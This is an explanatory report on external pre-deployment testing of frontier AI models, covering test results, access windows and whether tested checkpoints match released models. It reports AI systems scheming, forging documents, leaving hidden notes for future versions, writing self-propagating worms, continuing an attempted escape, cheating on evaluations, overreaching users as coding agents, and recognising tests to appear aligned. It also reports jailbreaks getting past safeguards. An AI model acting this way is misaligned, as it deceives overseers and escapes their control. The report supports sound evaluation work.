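The October version did much worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. Without the software it did much worse on sequences too, so asking the same questions in an ordinary chat would have understated its ability. US AISI warned that models can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others, and that questions about ordinary research don't measure how much a model could help with weapons. It thought uplift trials in a real laboratory would be more informative.

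Both institutes tested cyber abilities with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. US AISI took its 40 challenges from professional-level competitions and ended each attempt after 100 messages. UK AISI's experts rated most of its 47 challenges at one of the two lowest difficulty levels, technical non-expert (such as a software engineer) and apprentice (someone with one to three years in cybersecurity).

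UK AISI staff also helped the October version with three challenges it had failed, by giving hints or correcting its steps. The model could find some of the weaknesses and, in one case, plan a correct approach, but it didn't complete any of the three. These results are useful because a real attacker would probably work alongside the model.

The institute did not test social engineering, malicious code or knowledge of critical infrastructure, and it tried only one agent design. Fixing two faults in that design had raised the scores, which suggests that other improvements were possible. The October version did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones. This could mean that some of the public ones were in its training data, but there were too few challenges to tell.

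### Software, AI development and safeguards

In MLAgentBench, an agent has to improve a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies marine animals in undersea photographs. US AISI scored each result on a scale from 0% for the starting program to 100% for the best human entry, and allowed 60 messages per attempt. UK AISI's tasks covered software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, and would take a human expert between five minutes and 20 hours. UK AISI adapted just over half of its task families from METR's.

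UK AISI disclosed that it hadn't run some tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model. The institutes describe no test of the model's ability to operate a computer from screenshots, the most prominent new feature of the update. Anthropic reported testing this feature itself and having independent third parties try to misuse it.

Both institutes found that known jailbreaks could routinely get past the built-in safeguards they tested, as earlier research had found with other models.

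### What the June version added

The table shows the main scores from the US AISI and UK AISI report, with standard errors after ±. UK AISI showed its standard errors only in charts.

| Test | October version | June version | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, average per attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.3% ± 6.4 | 25.8% ± 6.5 (o1-preview) |
| Cybench, solved within 10 attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 35% (o1-preview) |
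| UK cyber, non-expert (29 challenges), within 10 attempts | 90% | 82% | 52% (GPT-4o) |
| UK cyber, apprentice (14 challenges), within 10 attempts | 36% | 29% | 0% (GPT-4o) |
| MLAgentBench | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 22.5% ± 6.3 (GPT-4o) |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 48% (GPT-4o) |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% | 0% (GPT-4o) |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 29% | 35% (GPT-4o) |

Most of the October version's large lead over GPT-4o in cyber-attacks and AI development was already present in the June version, which had been available to Anthropic's customers for four months. A comparison with GPT-4o alone would have overstated the update's own gains, which in several tests the institutes couldn't distinguish from zero.

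US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the official summary, lists the apprentice-level cyber result, 36% against 29%, among its key findings. There were 14 challenges, so this means five solved instead of four. The summary warns that smaller differences may fall within the margin of error, but a reader could easily take the seven-point gap for progress. In the results for individual Cybench challenges, the June version solved 14 of the 40 at least once and the October version solved 13.

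Some differences between the versions were larger. The October version solved 82% of the 17 non-expert challenges about exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 59% for the June version, and UK AISI counted this as a real improvement. The gain in general reasoning was 18 points. The best-supported gain may be in a family of tasks where the model has to notice that some of its tools are faulty. The October version succeeded 72% of the time on these tasks and the June version 61%, over about 1,000 attempts.

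The averages also combined changes in opposite directions. The two versions scored 66% and 64% overall in software engineering, but success at debugging small programs rose from 60% to 95%, while success at fixing simple faults on Linux machines fell from 86% to 76%. Some of this is probably luck, with 20 attempts at the first task and 50 at the second. Still, someone who saw only the average would have concluded that little had changed, even though Anthropic had measured a gain of nearly 16 points on SWE-bench Verified.

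The institutes found no statistically significant improvement on MLAgentBench. The gap was 11 points, and combining the two standard errors gives it an uncertainty of about nine points. The gain could have been real, but nine tasks were too few to show it.

### The o1 test in December

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and 13 days later US AISI and UK AISI published a joint report on it, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024). The report covered biology, cyber and software, but not safeguards. According to the report, specialists from the National Security Agency and three other American agencies helped with the cyber and biology tests. The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they published new scores for the two Claude versions a month after the first set.

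The copy of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts, added ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran the full tests. Even so, o1 succeeded at only 24% of UK AISI's faulty-tool tasks, compared with 73% for o1-preview. The institutes said a version better suited to tools might score higher and made no claims about other versions of o1. Their test may therefore have underestimated the abilities of the model OpenAI released.

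On Cybench, o1 solved 45% ± 8.0 of the challenges within ten attempts, and the best reference model solved 35% ± 7.6. The results on individual challenges are more informative than these averages. US AISI found that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, while the four reference models failed all 40 of theirs, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

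The December report is also an accidental check on the November one.

| Test | June version, Nov | June version, Dec | October version, Nov | October version, Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved within 10 attempts | 35% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| MLAgentBench | 46% | 30% | 57% | 49% |
| UK faulty-tool tasks | 61% | 60% | 72% | 72% |
| UK profit calculations | 30% | 63% | 87% | 93% |

For the first report, the institutes tested a pre-release copy of the October version, so the model itself might have changed slightly by December. The June version had been public for months, and both reports give the same identifier for it, so any change in its scores must come from chance or from how the institutes ran the tests.

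The two Claude versions switched ranks on Cybench between the two reports, which confirms that the difference of one challenge was not meaningful. The June version's score for calculating profits, based on 30 attempts in each report, doubled. The faulty-tool scores, based on at least 1,000 attempts, hardly changed.

The June version's 16-point fall on MLAgentBench is harder to explain. US AISI had doubled the number of attempts to ten, raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and capped how long tools could run. The published December results also cover eight tasks instead of nine, but leaving out the ninth would have lowered the June version's November score by only about two points. o1's December score of 48% looks about equal to the June version's November score of 46%, but the June version scored only 30% when tested in December with the same set-up as o1. Testers therefore need to rerun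 the reference model whenever they change the set-up, which takes time away from testing the new one.

The gap between the two Claude versions on MLAgentBench grew to 19 points, about twice its uncertainty. This is stronger evidence than the November result that the updated model was better at AI development. The new result appeared eight weeks after the update's release, in a report about another company's model.

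### METR's separate test

METR also assessed the October version and reported on it together with o1 in January 2025, about three months after the Claude update came out. METR tested how well the models could carry out tasks on their own, so its work overlapped more with the institutes' software tests than with their biology or cyber tests. Like the institutes, it had an early copy of o1, not the released model.

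The two Claude versions did perform differently on METR's tasks. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) ranked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, level with the June version and below both the October version and o1. The ranking doesn't show how large the gap was, but it came from a different set of tests and agrees with the institutes' December result.

METR was also developing tests of AI research. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, its founder Beth Barnes showed preliminary results for the October version on unusual machine-learning problems. In one, the agent had to build a language model without using division or exponentiation, so a memorised solution wouldn't work. For comparison, METR had collected about 44 days of work by human experts. METR and the institutes had both resorted to calling the versions "old" and "new", and Barnes asked Anthropic to fix its naming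 schemes.

### What the test could change

US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published their report four weeks after it. They mention no changes that Anthropic made as a result. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, so the report could not have served as an approval or a veto.

Anthropic placed the model at AI Safety Level 2, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. In its addendum, Anthropic wrote that it saw no signs of catastrophic risk in the model's new computer skills, which it put at the same level. The institutes' published results gave little reason to disagree. The model solved about a third of the apprentice-level cyber challenges and trailed human experts in three of the five biology categories. Its weak safeguards mattered less because it had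 little dangerous ability. This case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the institutes had found a much more dangerous model.

The institutes' report came out four weeks after the update, so customers had to decide whether to adopt the update without seeing the results. The report was still useful in November 2024 because the October version was new. At today's pace of updates, a report published that late might describe a version customers had already stopped using.

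On 17 January 2025, METR raised the broader objection that testing before deployment isn't an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. A company's own staff may use a new model for weeks before any outsider has access, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during that time.

### Whether later updates got an equally full report

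The o1 report comes closest, if o1 counts as an update to o1-preview. It has similar detail on three of the four areas and goes further in places, with more attempts and open-ended versions of some biology questions.

Later public reports on updates tend to cover fewer topics. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for risk of catastrophic loss of control before its release in November 2025, and did the same kind of work on GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. In these reports, METR judges what the results mean for risk, which the institutes largely avoided in the joint test, but it doesn't cover biological weapons or how well the models' safeguards resist attack. UK AISI's published results for GPT-6.2 Astra concern cyber-attacks.

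An outside group may have tested a later update just as broadly without publishing the results, as UK AISI kept its biology findings private for both 2024 models.

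## How many days testers get and what fits into them

Neither institute said how many days it had with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testers and developers have given figures for some later models, and most are about a week. The EU Code and a standard written by evaluators both give a figure of 20 business days, or four weeks.

### Access windows on record

The fullest list is miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it but still advises readers to consult the original documents. The list agrees with Anthropic's system card on UK AISI's and Apollo Research's testing of Opus 4.6. The table's other figures come from the list, except the one for Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from Charnock and colleagues. The last column counts the weekdays in each period, without adjusting for public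 holidays.

| Model | Release | Tester | Reported time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Feb 2024 | Not named | "A number of weeks" of access | Unclear |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | Access from 28 Aug, tests ended 9 Sep | 9 |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | METR | Access from 3 Sep, tests ended 9 Sep | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days of access | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
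| o3 and o4-mini | Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not named | One week of access | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release | 15 of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Access from 22 Sep (UK AISI); under a week (Apollo) | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 Nov 2025 | METR | Two weeks of work | About 10 |
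| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days of testing from 13 Nov | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days of testing | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint on 24 Jan, length of access not stated | 8 at most |
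| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |

Leaving aside Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-5 is the only model here whose tester may have had access for 20 weekdays. METR got its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release. It worked on the model for about three of those four weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August. It is unclear whether METR still had access after that.

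METR had two to three weeks with o3, three with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all OpenAI models. No tester in the table is known to have had much more than a week with an Anthropic model. This doesn't prove that Anthropic gives testers less time for comparable work, because only one of the Anthropic rows concerns METR and the other testers were doing different work.

miclchen included only releases for which somebody had published a duration, and this could distort the picture in either direction. Testers often mention the length of a window to explain the limits of a result, so short windows may be over-represented. On the other hand, a developer that allowed only a day or two has little reason to advertise it. The list also ends with GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether windows have grown or shrunk since April 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and later models, the best places to look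 for a figure are the system card's account of outside testing and the limitations that the tester lists in its own report.

Some earlier outside testers had much longer. Experts recruited by OpenAI began testing snapshots of GPT-4o in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch on 13 May. Their ten weeks aren't directly comparable with METR's three, because they were looking for faults in a series of unfinished versions, which is less structured than running a fixed set of tests on one version.

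### Days of access and days of work

Some figures in the table measure how long the tester has access to the model. Others measure work, the time the tester spends on the evaluation, which is normally shorter. miclchen warns that getting a model seven days before launch doesn't mean having seven days to evaluate it.

Seven days of access include only five working days, and access can start on a weekend. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and a second on the following Monday. Testers also have to finish early enough for the developer to act on their findings before the release. METR shared its preliminary results six days before the release of GPT-5 and five days before that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

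OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR may have included some analysis and writing after its access ended.

The number of people matters too. Ten testers working for three days put in as many hours as three testers working for ten days, but they can't do the same evaluation, because some steps have to wait for the results of others.

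### The steps of a test

The table lists the steps in their usual order, though testers go back and forth between the middle ones.

| Step | What the tester does | Possible without the new model? | Effect of a short window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Prepares tasks, isolated machines and the software that connects them to the model | Mostly | Small if the tests exist already; new tests are out of reach |
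| Elicitation | Tries prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the model's full ability | No | Standard prompts only, so scores may be too low |
| Debugging | Finds failures that the test caused, such as a broken tool | Only for faults that also affect older models | Technical faults count as failures by the model |
| Full runs | Runs every task the planned number of times | No | Fewer tasks or fewer attempts |
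| Reruns | Repeats runs that went wrong, and reruns the reference models if the set-up has changed | Only for reference models | Often none |
| Analysis | Reads transcripts for cheating, deliberate underperformance and lucky guesses | Yes, if the tester can keep the transcripts | Slips until after the release |
| Write-up | Reports findings and their limits | Yes | The developer decides on preliminary results |

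Elicitation, debugging and reruns are most at risk because they need the new model and come in sequence. Suppose an agent needs 24 hours for a task, as in Anthropic's protein-design experiment with Opus 5. A tester can run 50 copies at once, if the developer allows that much traffic, so extra attempts take no extra days. But each time the tester finds a fault in the test and has to start again, the work takes another day. A three-day window allows two corrections at most, and the last run would end just as access did.

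Charnock and colleagues argue that testers usually need at least about three weeks to design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software for the model or rerun what failed. With less time, they can still find obvious weaknesses using public benchmarks, basic prompting and simple red teaming. This is only a tendency. The American and British institutes reran their full tests of o1 after it had trouble with tools, and METR produced a detailed report from three weeks with GPT-5.

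Developers are also short of time, although they have the model for longer. Anthropic disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software testing Opus 4.6, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It judged the risk small for this model, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, thezvi objects to this growing automation and argues that capabilities are advancing too fast for Anthropic to maintain its formal testing procedures.

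Analysis can also continue long after release. Anthropic corrected several Opus 4.6 scores 12 and 29 days after the model came out, because a better method of detecting cheating had found more cases. On one web-search test, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent results and reran those problems with the leaked answers blocked. The model still solved eight of them, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The corrections were tiny, but nobody could have known their size in advance.

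### Two tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Besides CAISI's biology exercise, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 lists a cyber assessment by CAISI, a test by UK AISI and an attempt by Apollo. UK AISI and Apollo were both looking for signs of misalignment, and their work shows what testers can and can't do in a few days.

UK AISI spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. It ran the same kind of test on Opus 4.6 and two reference models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 refused to help with 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the other two. But when asked to pick out the test from two conversations, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus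 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

UK AISI could learn this much in three days because it already had a suitable set of tasks. It acknowledged that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, all about one kind of sabotage, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident that nobody would catch it. The model's skill at recognising tests also made the good result harder to trust.

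Because of that last problem, Apollo decided not to give any formal assessment. In preliminary testing, it saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated. If a model behaves well because it detects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do in real use. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time to develop. In a joint statement, Apollo and Anthropic warned readers not to treat Apollo's testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

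Apollo got its first checkpoint 12 days before the release, although miclchen reports that its real testing window was shorter. It may well have had more days than UK AISI, but it had nothing to report because its existing tests no longer worked well enough on this model, and building better ones meant starting again at the first step in the table.

Four weeks would have given Apollo a better chance, but perhaps not a good one, because testers don't yet have a reliable way to stop a capable model from recognising a test. Anthropic tried to reduce this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, which requires much deeper access than sending requests and reading answers. Of the two outside groups, UK AISI found that the model rarely mentioned being tested, while Apollo found that it often did. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the groups used different scenarios and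 may have tested different checkpoints.

Apollo's refusal was the right decision and useful to readers, though Anthropic still released the model. If Apollo had published "no egregious misalignment found" without the explanation, the card would have contained one more reassuring result from a respected tester.

### Where the 20 business days come from

The EU Code calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The other source for a minimum testing period is AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. The idea of a fixed minimum is older than both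 documents. NTIA, an American government agency that advises on technology policy, quoted an earlier proposal by Shevlane that standards or regulation could set a minimum duration for testing before deployment, including the time outsiders get.

AEF-1 is worded slightly more cautiously than the Code. As quoted by miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for the various stages of evaluating "substantially novel systems". A point release is often not substantially novel, so a developer could follow AEF-1 and still give testers less time for a small update. The Code gives its 20-day figure without this distinction, so the figure applies to updates of any size unless they qualify for the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models.

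AEF-1's sponsors include organisations that would benefit from longer windows, so it isn't a neutral estimate of how long a test takes. But those organisations have also tried to do the work in a week. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the developers, prefers assessments that are "fit-for-purpose" and doesn't want them in every case. That view has some merit, since UK AISI's three days were enough for a narrow comparison with two earlier models, while Apollo might have needed more than 20 days for a question that nobody yet knows how to answer well.

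### Time as one part of access

Charnock and colleagues' paper on external access lists time, access to the model, and information about the model as the three things testers need from a developer. It combines these into three levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: send requests, read answers and the chain of thought, use checkpoints and helpful-only copies, switch filters off | Grey-box: train the model further on the tester's data, see the probabilities behind its answers and how filters respond | White-box: see and change the network's internal activity, train it towards any goal, inspect the filters directly |
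| Information | System prompt, tools, risky subjects in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in the product | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large gains in ability | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

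Deeper access can save time. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 200 attempts, a tester who can only send requests needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word can calculate the chance of a short answer directly, often from a single request. This doesn't work nearly as well for long tasks with many steps. Extra information can also help testers interpret their results sooner, but a tester with three days can't read a thick file of internal reports.

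Charnock and colleagues conclude that access, information and time can only partly make up for one another. METR's test of o3 supports this. The Future of Life Institute (2026) quotes METR's admission that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", and argues that METR couldn't have detected deliberate underperformance without seeing the model's internal reasoning. Another three weeks of sending requests would probably not have changed that.

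The paper is less clear about time than about the other two. Its description of Level 1 mentions "insufficient time to re-run or design bespoke evaluations", yet Level 1 comes with at least 20 business days, which the paper elsewhere considers long enough for both. It is therefore unclear whether outsiders would get four weeks with each minor update, the main use the paper suggests for Level 1, or only a quick check. The paper also matches Level 1 to the Code's term "best practice", meaning what developers already generally do. That is plausible for black-box access but less so for time, since the paper reports windows of a week for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 and identifies no company that appeared to have given testers more than 20 business days.

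### The case for longer windows and what they cost

The main argument for a longer window is that testers would miss fewer dangerous abilities, because they could design tests for the particular model, correct their mistakes and repeat runs until the results were statistically solid. Charnock and colleagues point out that this would also reduce false alarms. A developer that disagrees with an outsider's worrying result therefore has something to gain from giving the outsider time to check it. Charnock and colleagues also expect governments and customers to trust safety claims more when outsiders have had time to examine them.

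They acknowledge that developers have to assign staff to supervise the testers for longer, that releases may be late, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that testers end up examining the wrong version.

The supervision seems the easiest to reduce. The authors suggest that developers appoint one person to deal with the testers, as companies in other industries do, and follow standards such as AEF-1 so that both sides spend less time negotiating terms. Both measures should make the second and third tests less work than the first, which helps when a company releases updates often.

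Delay is a bigger problem. If a developer finishes an update every five weeks and holds each one back for four weeks of outside testing, it can still release every five weeks, but each update will reach the public about a month later. A competitor that doesn't wait gains that month every time. The testers would also be busy with that model line for four weeks out of every five, and few groups have the staff to do that for several companies at once. The paper doesn't address this directly, because it assumes that a longer window means more expert hours.

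A developer can avoid the delay by letting testers start on a checkpoint while training continues, but this makes the third drawback worse. Apollo received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 in three days, and SecureBio divided its eight days between two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Such a check requires some further access but takes much less time than repeating the whole test.

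## Whether the tested checkpoint is the released model

Outside testers' results for a checkpoint may not apply to the released model. That depends on what the developer changed after the test, which often only the developer knows. Developers and testers have published enough about OpenAI's o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to compare the tested and released versions at least roughly.

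### How a test version can differ

Developers often continue post-training until shortly before release, partly to fix faults they found in their own tests. Outside testers who waited for the finished model would have only a few days to test it, so many start with an unfinished one.

Later training can change a model's behaviour a lot. When Anthropic asked early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 about their goals, the answers ranged from silly to malicious and included ending human civilisation. The final model typically stated only harmless goals. Other problems remained, however. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic trained against this so late that the released model still largely behaved this way.

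Even when the weights are identical, testers and the public may be using different systems. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The released Sol has classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it.

Test results also depend on reasoning effort and the system prompt. As a coding agent, Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. OpenAI has also seen stronger effects with system prompts that stress persistence. A tester using moderate effort and a neutral prompt might see less of the problem. For earlier models, OpenAI had added prompts urging caution to stop them from overwriting users' files. A tester who gave one of those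 models the same tools without the prompts would probably have seen a more careless agent than the public got.

### o1: a claim that earlier results still applied

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. In the original system card, OpenAI (2024) warned only in general terms that results for the model in use might vary slightly. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) added an explanation to the web copy of the card that names two checkpoints, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release". OpenAI had run its safety tests, such as those for refusals and jailbreaks, on the release version, but external red teaming and the Preparedness tests, which cover the most dangerous abilities, had used the near-final one.

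OpenAI argued that the base model was the same and that later post-training had brought only incremental improvements, including better format and instruction following. It therefore "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable".

Improvements like these can matter a great deal for an agent, because a command in the wrong format fails even if the model knows how to solve the task. The copy of o1 that the American and British institutes received had trouble formatting commands correctly, and did far worse than o1-preview on tasks with faulty tools. OpenAI says only that the institutes tested "a version of the o1 model". If that was the near-final checkpoint or an earlier one, later training may have fixed part of the problem.

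In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the commentator thezvi complained that o1's Preparedness scores were too low to take seriously, even for a weaker checkpoint. thezvi learned that the tested checkpoint was not the released model only after drafting a review, and had to rewrite it. The new version assumes that METR had the final o1, but METR, too, had an early copy.

On 17 December, OpenAI launched an improved o1, which the card doesn't cover. The institutes published their report on 18 December, and OpenAI added its explanation on 19 December. By then, the outside results were for a model at least one version behind the newest. The web page still gives 5 December as the date of its last update, so a reader has to find the footnote to learn when the explanation appeared.

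OpenAI was clearer about its smaller model, o3-mini. The *o3-mini System Card* again names both checkpoints and describes the later training as small and incremental. OpenAI used the near-final version only for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and ran everything else on the launched model, so its claim that little had changed is easier to believe.

### GPT-4.5: an early checkpoint and a final sweep

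METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. METR ran quick experiments using agent software tuned for o1 and put the model's abilities between those of GPT-4o and o1, which agreed with benchmark results OpenAI had shared. OpenAI (2025) ran automated Preparedness tests throughout training and then a final set on the launched model.

METR's work therefore applies to the released model because METR's results matched OpenAI's, and OpenAI retested the model it launched. That retest depends entirely on the developer, and automated tests can miss things. Still, GPT-4.5 scored below o1 on most of the Preparedness tests, so a modest difference between the tested checkpoint and the released model was unlikely to hide a new danger.

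### Claude Opus 4: advice about a version nobody released

Before releasing Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs, it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later versions of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo didn't think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe this way, but advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

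Anthropic published this advice in the system card and released a later version. It explained that the snapshot still had severe problems with obeying harmful system prompts, and that most of Apollo's scenarios had a system prompt telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic admitted that it had no results from the same tests on the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it believed that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

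Apollo Research later tested the released model too, and *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares it with the earlier checkpoint on seven tasks. The overall rate of scheming did not change significantly when the prompt gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. The rate roughly halved when the prompt gave a goal without this pressure or, in one task, no goal at all.

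This supports Anthropic only in part. The released model was better, but if the snapshot's main fault was obeying forceful instructions, a fix should have helped most with those instructions. And in the setting without pressure, the released Opus 4 still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models, so "in line with other deployed models" was too generous, at least on these tests.

Apollo Research also had doubts about its own advice. It hadn't known how Anthropic had trained the model, which safety level applied or what protections Anthropic would add, and it remained unsure whether it had been too cautious. It now thinks it should have recommended finding the cause of the scheming and doing more safety training before deployment. That would have been better advice about an unfinished model, because the developer could act on it before release.

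### GPT-5.6 Sol: the closest match

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version with reduced safeguards, and access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent.

This case was the closest match of the four, but the match was in the weights more than in the whole product. METR used its own agent software, at least in its time-horizon tests, and because it accessed the model through an interface, it had no obvious way to confirm which checkpoint it was testing. Even with the right version, the time-horizon measurement was unreliable because the model cheated.

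### Early or late access

Giving testers the model early leaves the developer time to act on a bad result. Anthropic could still train Opus 4 further after Apollo's warning, though it had already noticed much of the same behaviour and might have done so even without the warning.

Early versions can also show behaviour that later training hides. METR was reassured that Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR would worry if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A tester who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether it has stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it. In its account of METR's work on GPT-4.5, OpenAI similarly acknowledges that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a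 fully trained model.

Late access is better for judging what users will get, especially the filters, which a developer may still be adjusting in the last days. For dangerous abilities, an earlier checkpoint is usually good evidence if the later training was light, though light training can improve the skill that was holding the scores down, as it did with o1. Testers who can have only one version should probably take the early one for abilities and the late one for safeguards. An early main test with a short repeat on the final version would be better.

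### Checks that a reader or tester can make

| Check | What to look for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The same exact version name in the tester's report and the developer's documents, ideally with a date | Changes to filters or prompts that leave the name alone |
| Dates | Testing that ended before the last training; notes added to the card after release | The date when training stopped, which developers rarely publish |
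| Repeated tests | Similar scores on the public version, with the same tasks and set-up | Small changes and rare behaviour |
| Developer's statement | Which tests ran on which checkpoint, and what changed | Effects that the developer didn't expect |

In an appendix to the o1 card, OpenAI calls the version that Apollo tested "o1-redteam", which is neither of the two names in its explanation of the checkpoints. It was probably the near-final checkpoint, because OpenAI says external red teaming used that one.

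Repeating some tests on the released model depends least on the developer's word, since any tester can use the model once it is public. Suppose a checkpoint succeeded in 100 of 200 attempts at a fixed set of tasks, and the tester makes 200 more attempts with the released model. If the attempts are independent, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about five percentage points. A rise to 65% would be clear evidence of a difference, but a rise to 55% could easily be chance.

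Rare behaviour is much harder to check. If a model deceives its user in 2% of attempts and later training doubles this to 4%, a tester who runs 200 attempts on each version would expect four cases before the training and eight after it. The two-point gap is only slightly larger than its standard error of 1.7 points, so a repeat test this small would probably miss the change.

A drop in scores on the public version is also ambiguous. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, so an outsider repeating a hacking test might measure the filters instead of the model's ability.

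### Changes after release

A released model can also change, sometimes under the same name. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from the scores in earlier cards. The GPT-5.5 snapshot in that comparison may therefore differ from the one CAISI and UK AISI tested.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines this problem in bias tests of models from five providers over 13 months. The models consistently favoured an elite education when judging venture pitches, but for one model the detailed pattern of effects changed within a year while the name stayed the same. The study found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or a notice period. Providers stated notice periods of weeks to months, but broke them in both cases the study could check. When providers disclosed a change, they did so on a website and not in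 the model's responses, so an auditor who read only the responses would miss the notice.

If a provider replaces the model halfway through a test without announcing it, the average score describes neither version. If the provider sends only some of the requests to another version, the tester may mistake the difference in results for random variation. Before release, a tester can ask the developer to keep the checkpoint fixed. After release, the tester can run the same control tasks at the beginning, during the test and at the end, and discard or repeat the work if the scores shift.

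In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. They warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when an important assumption fails. Automated monitoring would check for changes in the model's responses and configuration.

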